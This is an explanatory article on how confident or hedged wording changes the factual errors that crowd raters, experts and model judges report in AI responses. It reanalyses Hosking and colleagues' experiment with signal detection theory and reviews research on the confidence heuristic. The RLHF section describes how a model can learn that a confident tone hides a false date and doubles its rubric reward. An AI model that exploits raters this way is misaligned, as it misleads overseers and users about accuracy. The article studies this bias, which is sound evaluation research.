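# How an assertive or confident style affects judgments of factual errors in AI responses

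## Rating a response one error type at a time

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on ratings to evaluate a model's responses and to train better models. The raters may be crowd workers, experts or other language models, and they often answer a narrow question, such as whether a response contains a factual error. Style should not affect the answer to such a question, since a date is right or wrong however confidently it is stated. Researchers have tested whether it does by varying the assertiveness of responses (how confidently a text presents its content, whether or not the content is true) and counting the errors that raters report.

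Take an invented case. A user asks when the Suez Canal opened and why it mattered. One response runs:

> I think the Suez Canal may have opened in 1859. It possibly shortened the sea route from London to Bombay by thousands of miles.

Another runs:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1859, without doubt. It clearly shortened the sea route from London to Bombay by thousands of miles.

The canal opened in 1869, not 1859, which is when digging began. Both responses therefore contain the same false date, and everything else in them is true. They differ only in their hedges, words that lower expressed certainty ("I think", "may", "possibly"), and their boosters, words that raise it ("without doubt", "clearly"). In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowd workers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers. If two groups of a hundred raters each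 read one version and were asked whether it contains a factual error, the group with the confident version would probably report the wrong date less often.

### Overall scores and single questions

A holistic judgment is one overall score or preference for a whole response. A criterion-level judgment is an answer to one specified question about it. Hosking and colleagues collected both. One group of crowd workers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group answered yes or no for each of ten error types, including refusal, repetition, bad formatting, irrelevance and factual error. The researchers told this second group to judge each error type separately where possible, so correct but irrelevant information should fail on relevance and still pass on factuality. They also told the group to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

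Scoring each error type separately is useful because an overall score hides what went into it. When Hosking and colleagues used a regression to predict overall scores from the reported errors, refusals lowered a score the most, and factual errors counted for much less. A developer who watched only the overall score could miss a rise in false statements. Separate scores can also expose a weakness in the rater that an overall score would hide. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for this kind of scoring, tested model judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare responses. On one test set, they recognised 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity.

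A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a response. The term comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised in a structure, divisible into mutually independent units, and verifiable by a rater. The finest-grained rubrics in its scheme consist of yes-or-no questions, so the rater never has to judge degree. The question about the Suez response is of this kind.

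Developers also use ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted ratings. The language model can therefore learn to produce anything that sways the raters.

RLHF in its usual form gives each response a single number. A rubric builds that number out of parts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response *y* to a request *x* as a weighted sum:

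r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here cₖ is the k-th criterion, s is the score on that criterion and wₖ is its weight. Suppose a rubric weights factual accuracy at 0.5, relevance at 0.3 and formatting at 0.2, and a rater scores each criterion 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The Suez response gets a reward of 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if the rater catches the false date, and 1 if the rater misses it. A tone that makes the rater miss the date therefore doubles the reward, even though none of the criteria covers tone.

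Such a change is contamination, because a feature that the criterion does not ask about alters the judgment on that criterion. Contamination can also arise indirectly through a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a response pulls the separate ratings towards one another. A rater who likes a response may therefore be lenient on every criterion. Chen and colleagues require the questions to be independent, but the answers to independent questions can still depend on one another. It is disputed whether splitting a judgment reduces the influence of style or only moves it into the separate ratings.

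The dispute matters in practice because developers already train on such scores. According to Shan and Shao, technical reports suggest that developers used rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though they often only partly document this.

### What counts as an error

A factuality error is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of what the request says. An inconsistency error, also called unfaithfulness, is a misstatement of information given in the request. A response can easily contain one without the other. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that says a canal opened in 1859, when it actually opened in 1869. Repeating 1859 in the summary would be a factuality error, but silently changing it to 1869 would be an inconsistency error, even though the new date is correct. Hosking and colleagues use a separate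 category, contradiction, for a response that conflicts with itself.

Experiments define error types differently. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed people step-by-step explanations that a model had written for its moral judgments and asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". A yes can mean an invented detail, a contradiction or a missing step. In both experiments, raters answer each question yes or no once per response, so the "number of errors" is the number of responses they flagged, and a response with five false dates counts the same as a response with one.

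The hedged claim "may have opened in 1859" expresses doubt about the date, so a generous rater could let it pass. But comparing the two Suez responses makes sense only if the wrong date counts as an error in both. Such generosity would lower the number of errors reported in hedged text, so it cannot explain why Hosking and colleagues found that cautious answers drew more reports of factual errors.

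### What assertiveness is not

Assertiveness is by definition separate from accuracy. The confident Suez response would be just as assertive with the right date. Assertiveness is also separate from calibration, which is the match between expressed confidence and the rate of being right over many statements, so a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model presents claims as 80% certain, about 80% of them are true. A model that writes "without doubt" before every claim is equally assertive whether 95% or 50% of its claims are true, but its confidence is close to justified only at 95%. A calibration score does not measure assertiveness either. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that common calibration measures mix a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to respond confidently or cautiously.

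Length and linguistic complexity are harder to separate from assertiveness in practice. Linguistic complexity means long words, technical terms and hard sentences. Researchers measure it by asking readers or by applying a reading-grade formula such as Flesch-Kincaid, which uses word and sentence length. Hosking and colleagues had raters score complexity and assertiveness from 1 to 5, and the raters tended to score simply worded responses as less assertive.

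How experimenters make a text assertive matters a lot. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, which produced entirely new responses. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Park and colleagues swapped individual words, using "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "obvious" in another, and checked that the swaps did not change the length. Swapping words tests tone more cleanly, but it leaves out most of what a model does when a user asks it to sound like an expert.

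### Splitting the question and splitting the text

Decomposition means replacing one judgment by several, and people use the word for two quite different procedures.

A developer can ask raters separately whether the Suez response is factually correct, whether it is relevant and whether it follows the requested format, instead of asking how good it is overall. The rater still reads the full response for each question, including "without doubt" and "clearly".

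A developer can also split the response into pieces and have a rater judge each one. The pieces may be sentences or atomic claims, which are short statements that a rater can check without the rest of the response. Both Suez responses yield the same atomic claim about the date: "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." A rater who sees only that sentence has no hedges or boosters to react to.

Splitting the text can remove the tone only if someone rewrites the pieces. If the confident response is only split at its full stops, "without doubt" stays attached to the false date. But rewriting also removes honest expressions of doubt, so a reader of the bare claim cannot tell that the original response expressed any uncertainty.

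The two procedures are easy to confuse because both use the word "atomic." In the atomic rubrics that Chen and colleagues describe, the small unit is the question, whereas an atomic claim is a small piece of the response. Shan and Shao make the same distinction in their survey. A checklist of small items divides the criteria, but the rater may still apply every item to the whole response. A developer can also do both. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Wu and colleagues trained a model on several detailed criteria, with scores for separate spans of text.

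### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for reporting

If raters report fewer errors in confident responses, confidence may be making the errors harder to see, but there are other possible explanations. Signal detection theory separates these explanations, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

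Suppose a rater reads 100 flawed responses, each with a factual error in it, and 100 sound ones. Reporting an error in a flawed response is a hit. Reporting an error in a sound response is a false alarm. Each response arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater, flawed responses more than sound ones on average, though with plenty of overlap. Sensitivity is how well the rater tells flawed from sound text, in other words how far apart the two groups lie on this scale of suspicion. The threshold is how much suspicion the rater needs before reporting an error. (Psychologists often call it the criterion, which invites confusion with the criteria of a rubric.)

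The invented figures below start from a rater who reports errors in 70% of flawed responses and 20% of sound ones, and change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Flawed responses | Sound responses | Hits | False alarms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Poorer detection | 100 | 100 | 58 | 31 | 89 |
| Greater reluctance to report | 100 | 100 | 58 | 12 | 70 |
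| Fewer real errors | 60 | 140 | 42 | 28 | 70 |

Poorer detection and greater reluctance to report errors both cut the hits from 70 to 58, so an experimenter who showed raters only flawed responses could not tell which had happened. Showing correct responses as well would distinguish the two causes through the false alarms. These rise when raters confuse correct and flawed responses more often, and fall when raters have only become more reluctant to report errors.

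The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The starting point gives 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37. Poorer detection roughly halves that to 0.70. Greater reluctance leaves it at 1.38, the same apart from rounding, but raises the threshold, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], from 0.16 to 0.49. These formulas assume that suspicion has the same spread for flawed and sound responses. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all three language models he tested on factual discrimination, so d′ is only an approximation for model judges.

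Both kinds of change occur when people judge news headlines. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurrying people reduced their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but did not change their threshold for calling a headline true. Political agreement changed the threshold instead. Participants were more willing to call a headline true when it suited their ideology, whether or not it was true, with no credible change in their sensitivity.

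Researchers have previously mistaken an increase in general scepticism for a better ability to tell true from false. Players of *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation, rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, and its designers took this as evidence that the game worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later re-analysis that included the ratings of true headlines. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from fake.

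An experiment on wording therefore needs sound responses as well as flawed ones. Park and colleagues used both, and their participants reported an error in 15.5% of the error-free explanations (the false-alarm rate), 39.4% of those with a missing step, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. By the formula above, d′ is about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions, so participants were much worse at noticing missing steps.

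In the last row of the table, the rater has not changed and still catches 70% of flawed responses and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. Reports fall from 90 to 70, the same total as for the reluctant rater, because fewer of the responses contain an error. When experimenters swap a few words in a fixed text, they can keep the real errors constant. When they ask a model to write a fresh response in a new tone, the errors may change too, and experimenters cannot detect this from the raters' reports alone. Someone has to establish independently which responses are wrong, so Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves. They concede that their judgments are an estimate of the true error rate and not strictly unbiased.

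## Crowd workers and experts counting errors in assertive and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues first studied ordinary responses and varied the tone only in a later experiment. They collected 900 responses to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description from an Amazon title and specification, or explain how to do something covered on wikiHow. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets.

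The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each rater saw a request with two responses from different sources and answered yes or no to whether each response contained each type of error. The researchers paired every response with one from each of the other four sources, so each response received four sets of answers. They took the majority answer and averaged any ties.

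The people who counted errors also gave each response an overall score at the end, but the researchers did not rely on those scores. Those scores matched the reported errors more closely than did scores from the separate group, who had never seen the list of error types, so checking for errors evidently changed what people valued in a response.

### Responses shown with the wrong request

As a check on the raters, one response in some of the pairs came from the right model but answered a different request. For example, a rater might see a question about gin above instructions for something unrelated. Raters scored the mismatched response lower than the other one more than 97% of the time, which suggests that most of them were paying attention.

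A mismatch should make a response irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, but not make it more repetitive or make true statements false. The raters did report more irrelevance and inconsistency, and no more repetition, refusal or bad formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which their instructions had warned against.

Raters judging factuality as a separate criterion can therefore count a fault that belongs to another criterion, even when the tone hasn't changed. However, some of the errors they report may be real, because some statements in these tasks are true or false only relative to a request. If a description written for a kettle appears under a request about a lamp, "this product boils water in three minutes" is arguably a false statement about the lamp. This could explain some of the extra reports on product descriptions, but it is a less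 plausible explanation for how-to questions.

The raters also disagreed about factuality more than about other errors. For 200 random pairs, the researchers collected five duplicate sets of ratings and calculated Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement beyond chance. It was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which they call good. The formula is

AC1 = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the proportion of cases in which two raters agree and e is the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no answers, e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of yes answers. Suppose, for illustration, that individual raters answered yes 20% of the time. Then e is 0.32, and an AC1 of 0.64 means that two raters agreed on about 76% of responses. But two people who each flagged a fifth of the responses at random would agree on 68% of them. A respectable AC1 can therefore go with quite weak agreement about which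 responses contain the errors.

### Four hidden instructions

Because of the mismatched responses, the researchers suspected that other features were also affecting the error counts. They generated 1,500 new responses to the same kinds of request, adding a hidden instruction about style to most of the requests. They used the same four models plus Llama 2 13B Chat. All five date from around 2023, so the error rates below are weak evidence about current models, although the habits of human readers have presumably changed less.

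For low assertiveness, the model was told to give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. For high assertiveness, it was told to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it were very knowledgeable. Two more instructions varied linguistic complexity. One was to use short words and simple language, as if talking to a child, and the other was to use long words and technical terms, as if the model were an expert. A baseline set had no style instruction. The raters never saw the instructions.

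One group of raters gave overall scores, a second answered yes or no for each of seven error types, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Nobody could do more than one kind of rating. The third group's scores confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

The error raters were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time for it. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and the researchers report a median of over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time the rater had to read the request (sometimes a full news article) and both responses, answer seven questions about each response, give the overall scores and check facts.

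### Factual errors found by the crowd and by the experts

The researchers rated 300 responses themselves and call these ratings "expert" annotations; the quotation marks are theirs. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each group reported a factual error, excluding responses marked as refusals. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the other three are calculated from the published percentages.

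| Hidden instruction | Crowd | Experts | Crowd as a share of experts | Implied expert count | 95% interval for the expert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 12 of 59 | 12–32% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 6 of 48 | 6–25% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 14 of 57 | 15–37% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 15 of 60 | 16–37% |
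| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 11 of 59 | 11–30% |

Crowd workers reported far fewer factual errors than the experts did in every condition. They also reported about three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, whereas the experts found about twice as many in assertive responses as in cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues conclude that people trust assertive responses more and are less likely to find the errors in them.

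The ratios in the fourth column, 57% for cautious responses and 9% for assertive ones, are upper limits on the share of flawed responses that the crowd caught. The actual shares could be lower, because the percentages don't show whether the crowd and the experts flagged the same responses. For example, if the crowd rate of 7.1% applied to the 48 cautious responses that the experts seem to have checked, the crowd would have reported errors in about three of them. All three could be among the six responses that contained an error, or all three could be false alarms.

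The crowd percentages also seem to cover every response except refusals, while the expert percentages cover only the sample. The crowd figures are majority verdicts, so if only one of four raters notices a false date, the other three outvote them. Suppose the style experiment also had four raters per response, each with an independent 30% chance of noticing an error. The recorded rate would be only about 22%, and with a 20% chance it would be about 10%. The low crowd rates therefore understate how often individual raters noticed errors.

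### Whether real errors could explain the difference

The crowd may have reported fewer errors in assertive responses because those responses contained fewer. The expert ratings were meant to rule this out, but the sample is small. The paper gives no counts for each condition, but its percentages for all the error types fit 59, 48, 57, 60 and 59 responses. These total 283, and refusals would account for the remaining 17. If so, the experts found factual errors in 14 of 57 assertive responses and 6 of 48 cautious ones. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +26, so the expert sample does not establish that assertive responses contained more errors.

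The case for an effect on the crowd doesn't need it to, however. Let p be the proportion of responses that contain a factual error, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The proportion that the crowd reports is

R = pH + (1 − p)F = F + p(H − F)

If the raters treated cautious and assertive responses alike, H and F would be the same for both, and any difference in R would equal the difference in p multiplied by H − F. Since H − F cannot be more than 1, the reported error rate could not fall by more than the real error rate. The crowd's reported error rate was 4.9 points lower for assertive responses than for cautious ones, so the real error rate would have to be at least 4.9 points lower too. The largest drop within the interval for the expert ratings is only 3 points.

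In other words, if 12.5% is the right figure for the cautious responses, no more than 7.6% of the assertive ones could contain factual errors. The experts would then have to be wrong about 10 of the 14 assertive responses they marked, even if the crowd caught every error and never raised a false alarm. With a more realistic crowd, the experts would have to be wrong about even more of them. I think this is the best reason to accept that the raters treated the two kinds of response differently.

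The crowd figures are also subject to sampling error. If the 1,500 responses were divided equally between the five conditions, the crowd reported factual errors in roughly 16 cautious responses and 6 or 7 assertive ones. The 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 9 points. Neither rate differs clearly from the baseline of 4.3%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the ratings as independent even though the same person could take part up to 200 times.

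The paper's own measure is the gap between crowd and experts, which widened from 5.4 points for cautious responses to 22.3 for assertive ones. About 12 of those 17 extra points come from the experts marking more errors and about 5 from the crowd reporting fewer. An interval for the widening runs from roughly 1 to 32 points, so the data support an effect of assertiveness but leave its size very uncertain.

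The totals also don't show that people missed more errors in assertive responses. Suppose the crowd caught 5% of the flawed responses regardless of tone. Their reports would still match the published totals if the false-alarm rate was about 7.4% for cautious responses and 1.3% for assertive ones. In that case, assertiveness would have reduced false alarms without hiding any more errors. Testing this would require comparing the crowd's and experts' judgments of each response.

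Hosking and colleagues released their code and data, including a separate interface configuration for the expert annotations, so such a comparison should be feasible. No reanalysis or direct replication seems to have been published, though one may exist. A reanalysis would still have only about 20 flawed responses across the two assertiveness conditions.

### The experts

The experts wrote the paper themselves and knew what they were testing. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) gives as a reason to trust their ratings that they "had a vested interest" and so took the time to check each output carefully. That interest may well have made them more thorough than the crowd workers, who had three minutes per pair, but it could also have led them to look harder for errors where they expected the crowd to have missed some.

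Experimenters usually guard against this by hiding the condition from the raters. Neither the paper nor Hosking's later account says whether the authors hid it from themselves when they rated the responses. Hiding the labels would have helped only partly, since an authoritative response is easy to recognise from its wording. If the authors had marked errors in three fewer assertive responses and three more cautious ones, the two expert rates would have been about equal, at 19%, and most of the widening gap would have disappeared.

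But the argument from the crowd's reports would still hold, because equal error rates from the experts would not explain the drop from 7.1% to 2.2% in those reports. Doubts about the experts mostly weaken the estimate of the gap's size and the claim that assertive responses were actually less accurate.

### Other changes in the responses

Even if the raters did treat assertive and cautious responses differently, tone may not be the reason, because the instructions produced new responses that differed in much more than their hedges and boosters.

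The paper includes some responses to a question about how to make sloe gin, a liqueur made by steeping sloes in gin. With the assertive instruction, Command 52B gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, which was to act as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, it said that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how ordinary gin is made, wrongly claiming that distillation removes the alcohol. A rater could have preferred the recipe for good reasons unrelated to confidence.

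With the cautious instruction, 24% of responses were refusals, compared with 3.5% in the baseline condition. The researchers left refusals out of their main results because raters find them harder to interpret, and they say that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But leaving them out makes the comparison uneven, because the cautious group then includes only requests that a model answered despite being told to act ignorant, while the assertive group includes nearly every request.

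The crowd's answers about other errors point to a further complication:

| Error type | Crowd, cautious | Crowd, assertive | Experts, cautious | Experts, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 7.1% | 2.2% | 12.5% | 24.6% |
| Inconsistency | 8.5% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| Repetition | 2.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| Relevance | 14.6% | 3.9% | 14.6% | 5.3% |
| Formatting | 9.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
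| Contradiction | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The crowd reported every type of error more often in the cautious responses, and reported irrelevance nearly four times as often. Hosking and colleagues write that assertiveness had no significant effect on the crowd's estimates of contradiction, relevance or formatting errors, which fairly describes the gap between crowd and experts but hardly the crowd's own rates. The experts also found more irrelevance and bad formatting in the cautious responses, so the crowd had probably noticed a real difference. But the experts found more factual errors, inconsistency and repetition in the assertive responses.

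Irrelevance alone led people to report more factual errors in the mismatched responses. The cautious responses were also more often irrelevant than the assertive ones, so people may have reported some of the extra errors because the responses strayed off topic, as the gin answer did, and not because they hedged. The published figures are not enough to separate these two explanations. A cleaner test would compare only cautious and assertive responses that the experts had judged acceptable in relevance and formatting.

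Some of the apparent effect of caution could also be an effect of length, if people distrust short answers. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which is how the researchers explain why the experts found fewer errors in them. In the experiment with ordinary responses, the crowd reported more factual errors in both short and long responses than in medium-length ones. Experimenters can separate the two effects by varying length as well as tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments that did this, showing 179 participants model explanations that differed in uncertainty language and overall length. These experiments tested how people respond to uncertain wording, but did not replicate the error counts.

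Hosking and colleagues also grouped responses by how assertive the raters had found them, and the crowd reported fewer errors in the ones rated more assertive. This held even among baseline responses, where no instruction had distorted the content. But this is a correlation, and an obviously bad answer may seem less assertive because it is bad. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because raters saw the heading "Persuasiveness" and had to say how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. They could easily have found an answer persuasive because it was accurate or gave good reasons, in which case we should expect them to report few errors in it.

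### Long words and technical terms

The researchers had expected complex language to have the same effect as assertiveness, because a reader might take technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise and assume that the content is true. Raters' scores and a reading-grade formula both confirmed that the instructions changed the complexity of the language. But the crowd workers' rates of reported factual errors were 5.1% for simple responses, 4.3% for the baseline and 4.4% for complex ones, with no significant difference. In his later account, Hosking says that complexity "doesn't seem to be" a source of bias.

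This comparison found no effect of complexity, but it could have missed a fairly small one. Assuming again about 300 responses per condition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points more reports for complex responses to about 4 points more for simple ones. Reports dropped by only about 2 points from baseline to assertive responses, and an effect of complexity of that size would fall within this interval.

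The paper also concludes from the expert ratings that complex responses were less likely to contain factual errors. The percentages imply 15 errors in 60 simple responses and 11 in 59 complex ones. The interval for that difference is about −9 to +21 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Responses that raters scored as more complex had somewhat fewer reported errors, though this relationship was weaker than the one for perceived assertiveness. Complexity may not be the cause, because the complexity and assertiveness scores were correlated. The paper reports no comparison of responses that differ in complexity but have the same level of perceived assertiveness.

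Research on science writing gives reason to doubt that complex language makes a text more believable. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe an earlier experiment in which people without medical training read medical arguments. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Readers agreed more with the claims in the easy version, were more confident in their judgment and felt less need to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

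Scharrer and colleagues then tested whether the effect of easy wording also holds for claims people already have an opinion about. They gave texts about the causes of climate change to 43 students who firmly believed that humans are responsible. Easy wording made a difference when the text supported this belief, but not when it contradicted it.

Other studies have found the reverse, that texts with references, methodological details and other scientific features can seem more credible than texts without them. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) call this the scientificness effect in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*. But in their own experiment, 179 people watched animated summaries of research, and those who saw plain-language versions rated the studies as more credible than those who saw versions based on the scientific abstracts. A video warning about the bias made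 no difference.

None of these studies asked people to find factual errors, and a reader can notice a wrong date in a text they find credible overall. But the studies do show that complexity could push error reports in either direction. If technical language impresses some readers and puts others off, the two reactions could cancel out on average, which could explain why the crowd's rate of error reports stayed flat.

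The reaction may also depend on who or what is rating. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human preferences with those of reward models and found that the reward models favoured responses containing jargon more than people did. It measured preferences between whole responses, though, and a rater can prefer the more technical answer without believing it contains fewer errors.

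## Why confident wording changes the number of errors people report

Confident wording could lower the number of errors people report in several ways, and the totals Hosking and colleagues published fit more than one of them. Readers may take confidence as evidence that the writer knows the subject, check fewer facts in a text that sounds certain, or form a better overall impression of the text and then judge its errors more leniently. The hedges in the cautious version may also affect the count. "May have opened in 1859" is a weaker claim than "opened in 1859", and the hedge also shows readers which statement to doubt.

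The table gives what each explanation predicts when raters see a confident version of a text instead of a hedged one.

| Explanation | Errors reported in flawed text | Errors reported in sound text | Checking | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence suggests knowledge | Fewer | Fewer | Same or less | The effect shrinks once readers know how often the writer is right |
| Readers check confident text less | Fewer, mainly for errors that need looking up | About the same | Less | The effect disappears if nobody can look anything up |
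| A good impression spreads | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Readers also report fewer unrelated faults, such as bad formatting |
| Hedged statements claim less | More | More | Same | Readers excuse errors that carry a hedge |
| Hedges show where to look | Fewer | Fewer | Less, for the statements in question | The difference lies in the sentences that carried hedges |

The explanations can also work together. For example, someone who takes confidence for knowledge has less reason to check.

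### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, who each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three.

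The third experiment comes closest to counting errors, because it tested how many correct judgments the students thought each advisor had made. A judgment was correct if the advisor leaned the right way, so an advisor who gives a stock a 60% chance of rising and one who gives it 95% are both right if it rises and both wrong if it falls. Students still tended to credit the more confident advisor with more correct judgments, "even when that is not the case", as Stone put it in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

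A 1978 study of courtroom testimony by Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr found something similar for wording. People read or heard a witness give the same evidence in a "powerful" or a "powerless" style, and they found the witness less credible in the powerless style, which was full of hedges and hesitations. But that style also contained intensifiers such as "very" and "really", which resemble boosters. An experimenter who adds "definitely" to a text may therefore be testing something different from one who removes "perhaps", even though both would describe the result as more assertive.

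If confidence only changes how many errors a rater expects, it should change the threshold for reporting an error but not the rater's sensitivity. Suppose a rater wants to give as many right answers as possible and considers a missed error exactly as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then

c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the proportion of responses that the rater expects to contain an error. Take a rater with a sensitivity of 1.37, as at the starting point of the earlier table. If hedged wording leads this rater to expect errors in 40% of responses, the rater will report errors in 65% of flawed responses and 16% of sound ones. If confident wording lowers the expectation to 20%, the figures fall to 37% and 4%. The rater is just as good at telling flawed from sound text, but now misses most of the errors.

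The most direct evidence on AI answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question with a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose multiple-choice and trivia questions on which the models' accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Participants overestimated that accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates also changed with the level of confidence (low, medium or high) expressed in an explanation's opening words.

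Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions alone, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. This favours the view that readers take confidence as a sign of knowledge over the view that confidence makes them check less, since these participants could hardly check the answers anyway. Longer explanations also raised participants' estimates, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Readers may take length as another sign of knowledge, or they may have a better impression of a fuller explanation. However, participants were giving a probability for one answer, not searching a text for errors.

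### People who rejected a confident AI

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Their 373 participants read statements about events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true or a lie. Participants and a fictitious AI lie detector rated the statements on identical sliders from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true). The more confident the AI's rating was, the further participants' ratings were from it, especially when the AI called a statement a lie.

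Part of this result follows from measuring disagreement as the distance from the AI's position on the slider. A participant who answered −10 every time, regardless of the AI's confidence, would be 5 points from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 35 points from a confident one of −45. The measurement is probably not the whole explanation, because when the researchers considered only the size of the distance, it grew with confidence for verdicts of "lie" but not for verdicts of "true".

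Participants therefore seemed reluctant to follow a confident accusation. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume honesty and hesitate to accuse someone falsely. People who thought they could outperform the AI also tended to depart further from its verdicts. The experiment shows that confidence does not always persuade, but it is weak evidence against the confidence heuristic as an explanation of error counts. Accepting the AI's accusation meant calling a stranger a liar, whereas accepting a confident response in an error count only means answering no when asked whether it contains an error. The experiment also expressed confidence as a position on a slider, not in words.

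Some people may also distrust very high confidence. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones, in areas including financial advice and sports forecasts. This seems to conflict with the third experiment by Price and Stone, which suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident advisor. Forecasts also differ from statements about the past, because an expert should be unsure which team will win next week but has no similar reason to be unsure when the Suez Canal opened.

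### When confidence is worth relying on

Relying on confidence is reasonable if a speaker is confident more often when right than when wrong. Suppose a speaker is right 80% of the time, and sounds confident in 75% of the right statements but only 25% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a confident statement is right are

(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 12

or 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. For a hedged statement, the same calculation gives odds of 1.33 to 1, or 57%. A listener who pays attention to this speaker's confidence will therefore do better than one who ignores it.

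Now suppose the speaker sounds confident about everything. The second fraction becomes 1, and a confident statement is right 80% of the time, the same as the speaker's average. A listener who still assumes the old pattern will put the probability that it is right at 92%. The hidden instructions in Hosking and colleagues' experiment created much the same problem. The instructions set the tone before the model wrote anything, so the tone was a poor guide to which of the assertive responses contained errors.

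Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy in people too. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a police officer who shows a witness a lineup made up only of suspects, then assures the hesitant witness that the choice was clearly right. The witness becomes more confident without remembering anything more, and at trial the jury sees an honest person who is sure. Advisors may also exaggerate their confidence on purpose, and Van Zant (2021) explores why they might express more overconfidence when giving advice than people do when deciding in private.

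Confidence can make a speaker less credible when people know the speaker has been wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes two of the experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, but in versions where the witness got a time wrong, they found the uncertain witness more credible. In another, 103 participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. They initially found the confident one more credible, but favoured the other after learning that both had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day.

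According to MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid guide until they learn how well it matches the facts. Judging speakers by that match seems to be harder than judging them by confidence alone. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

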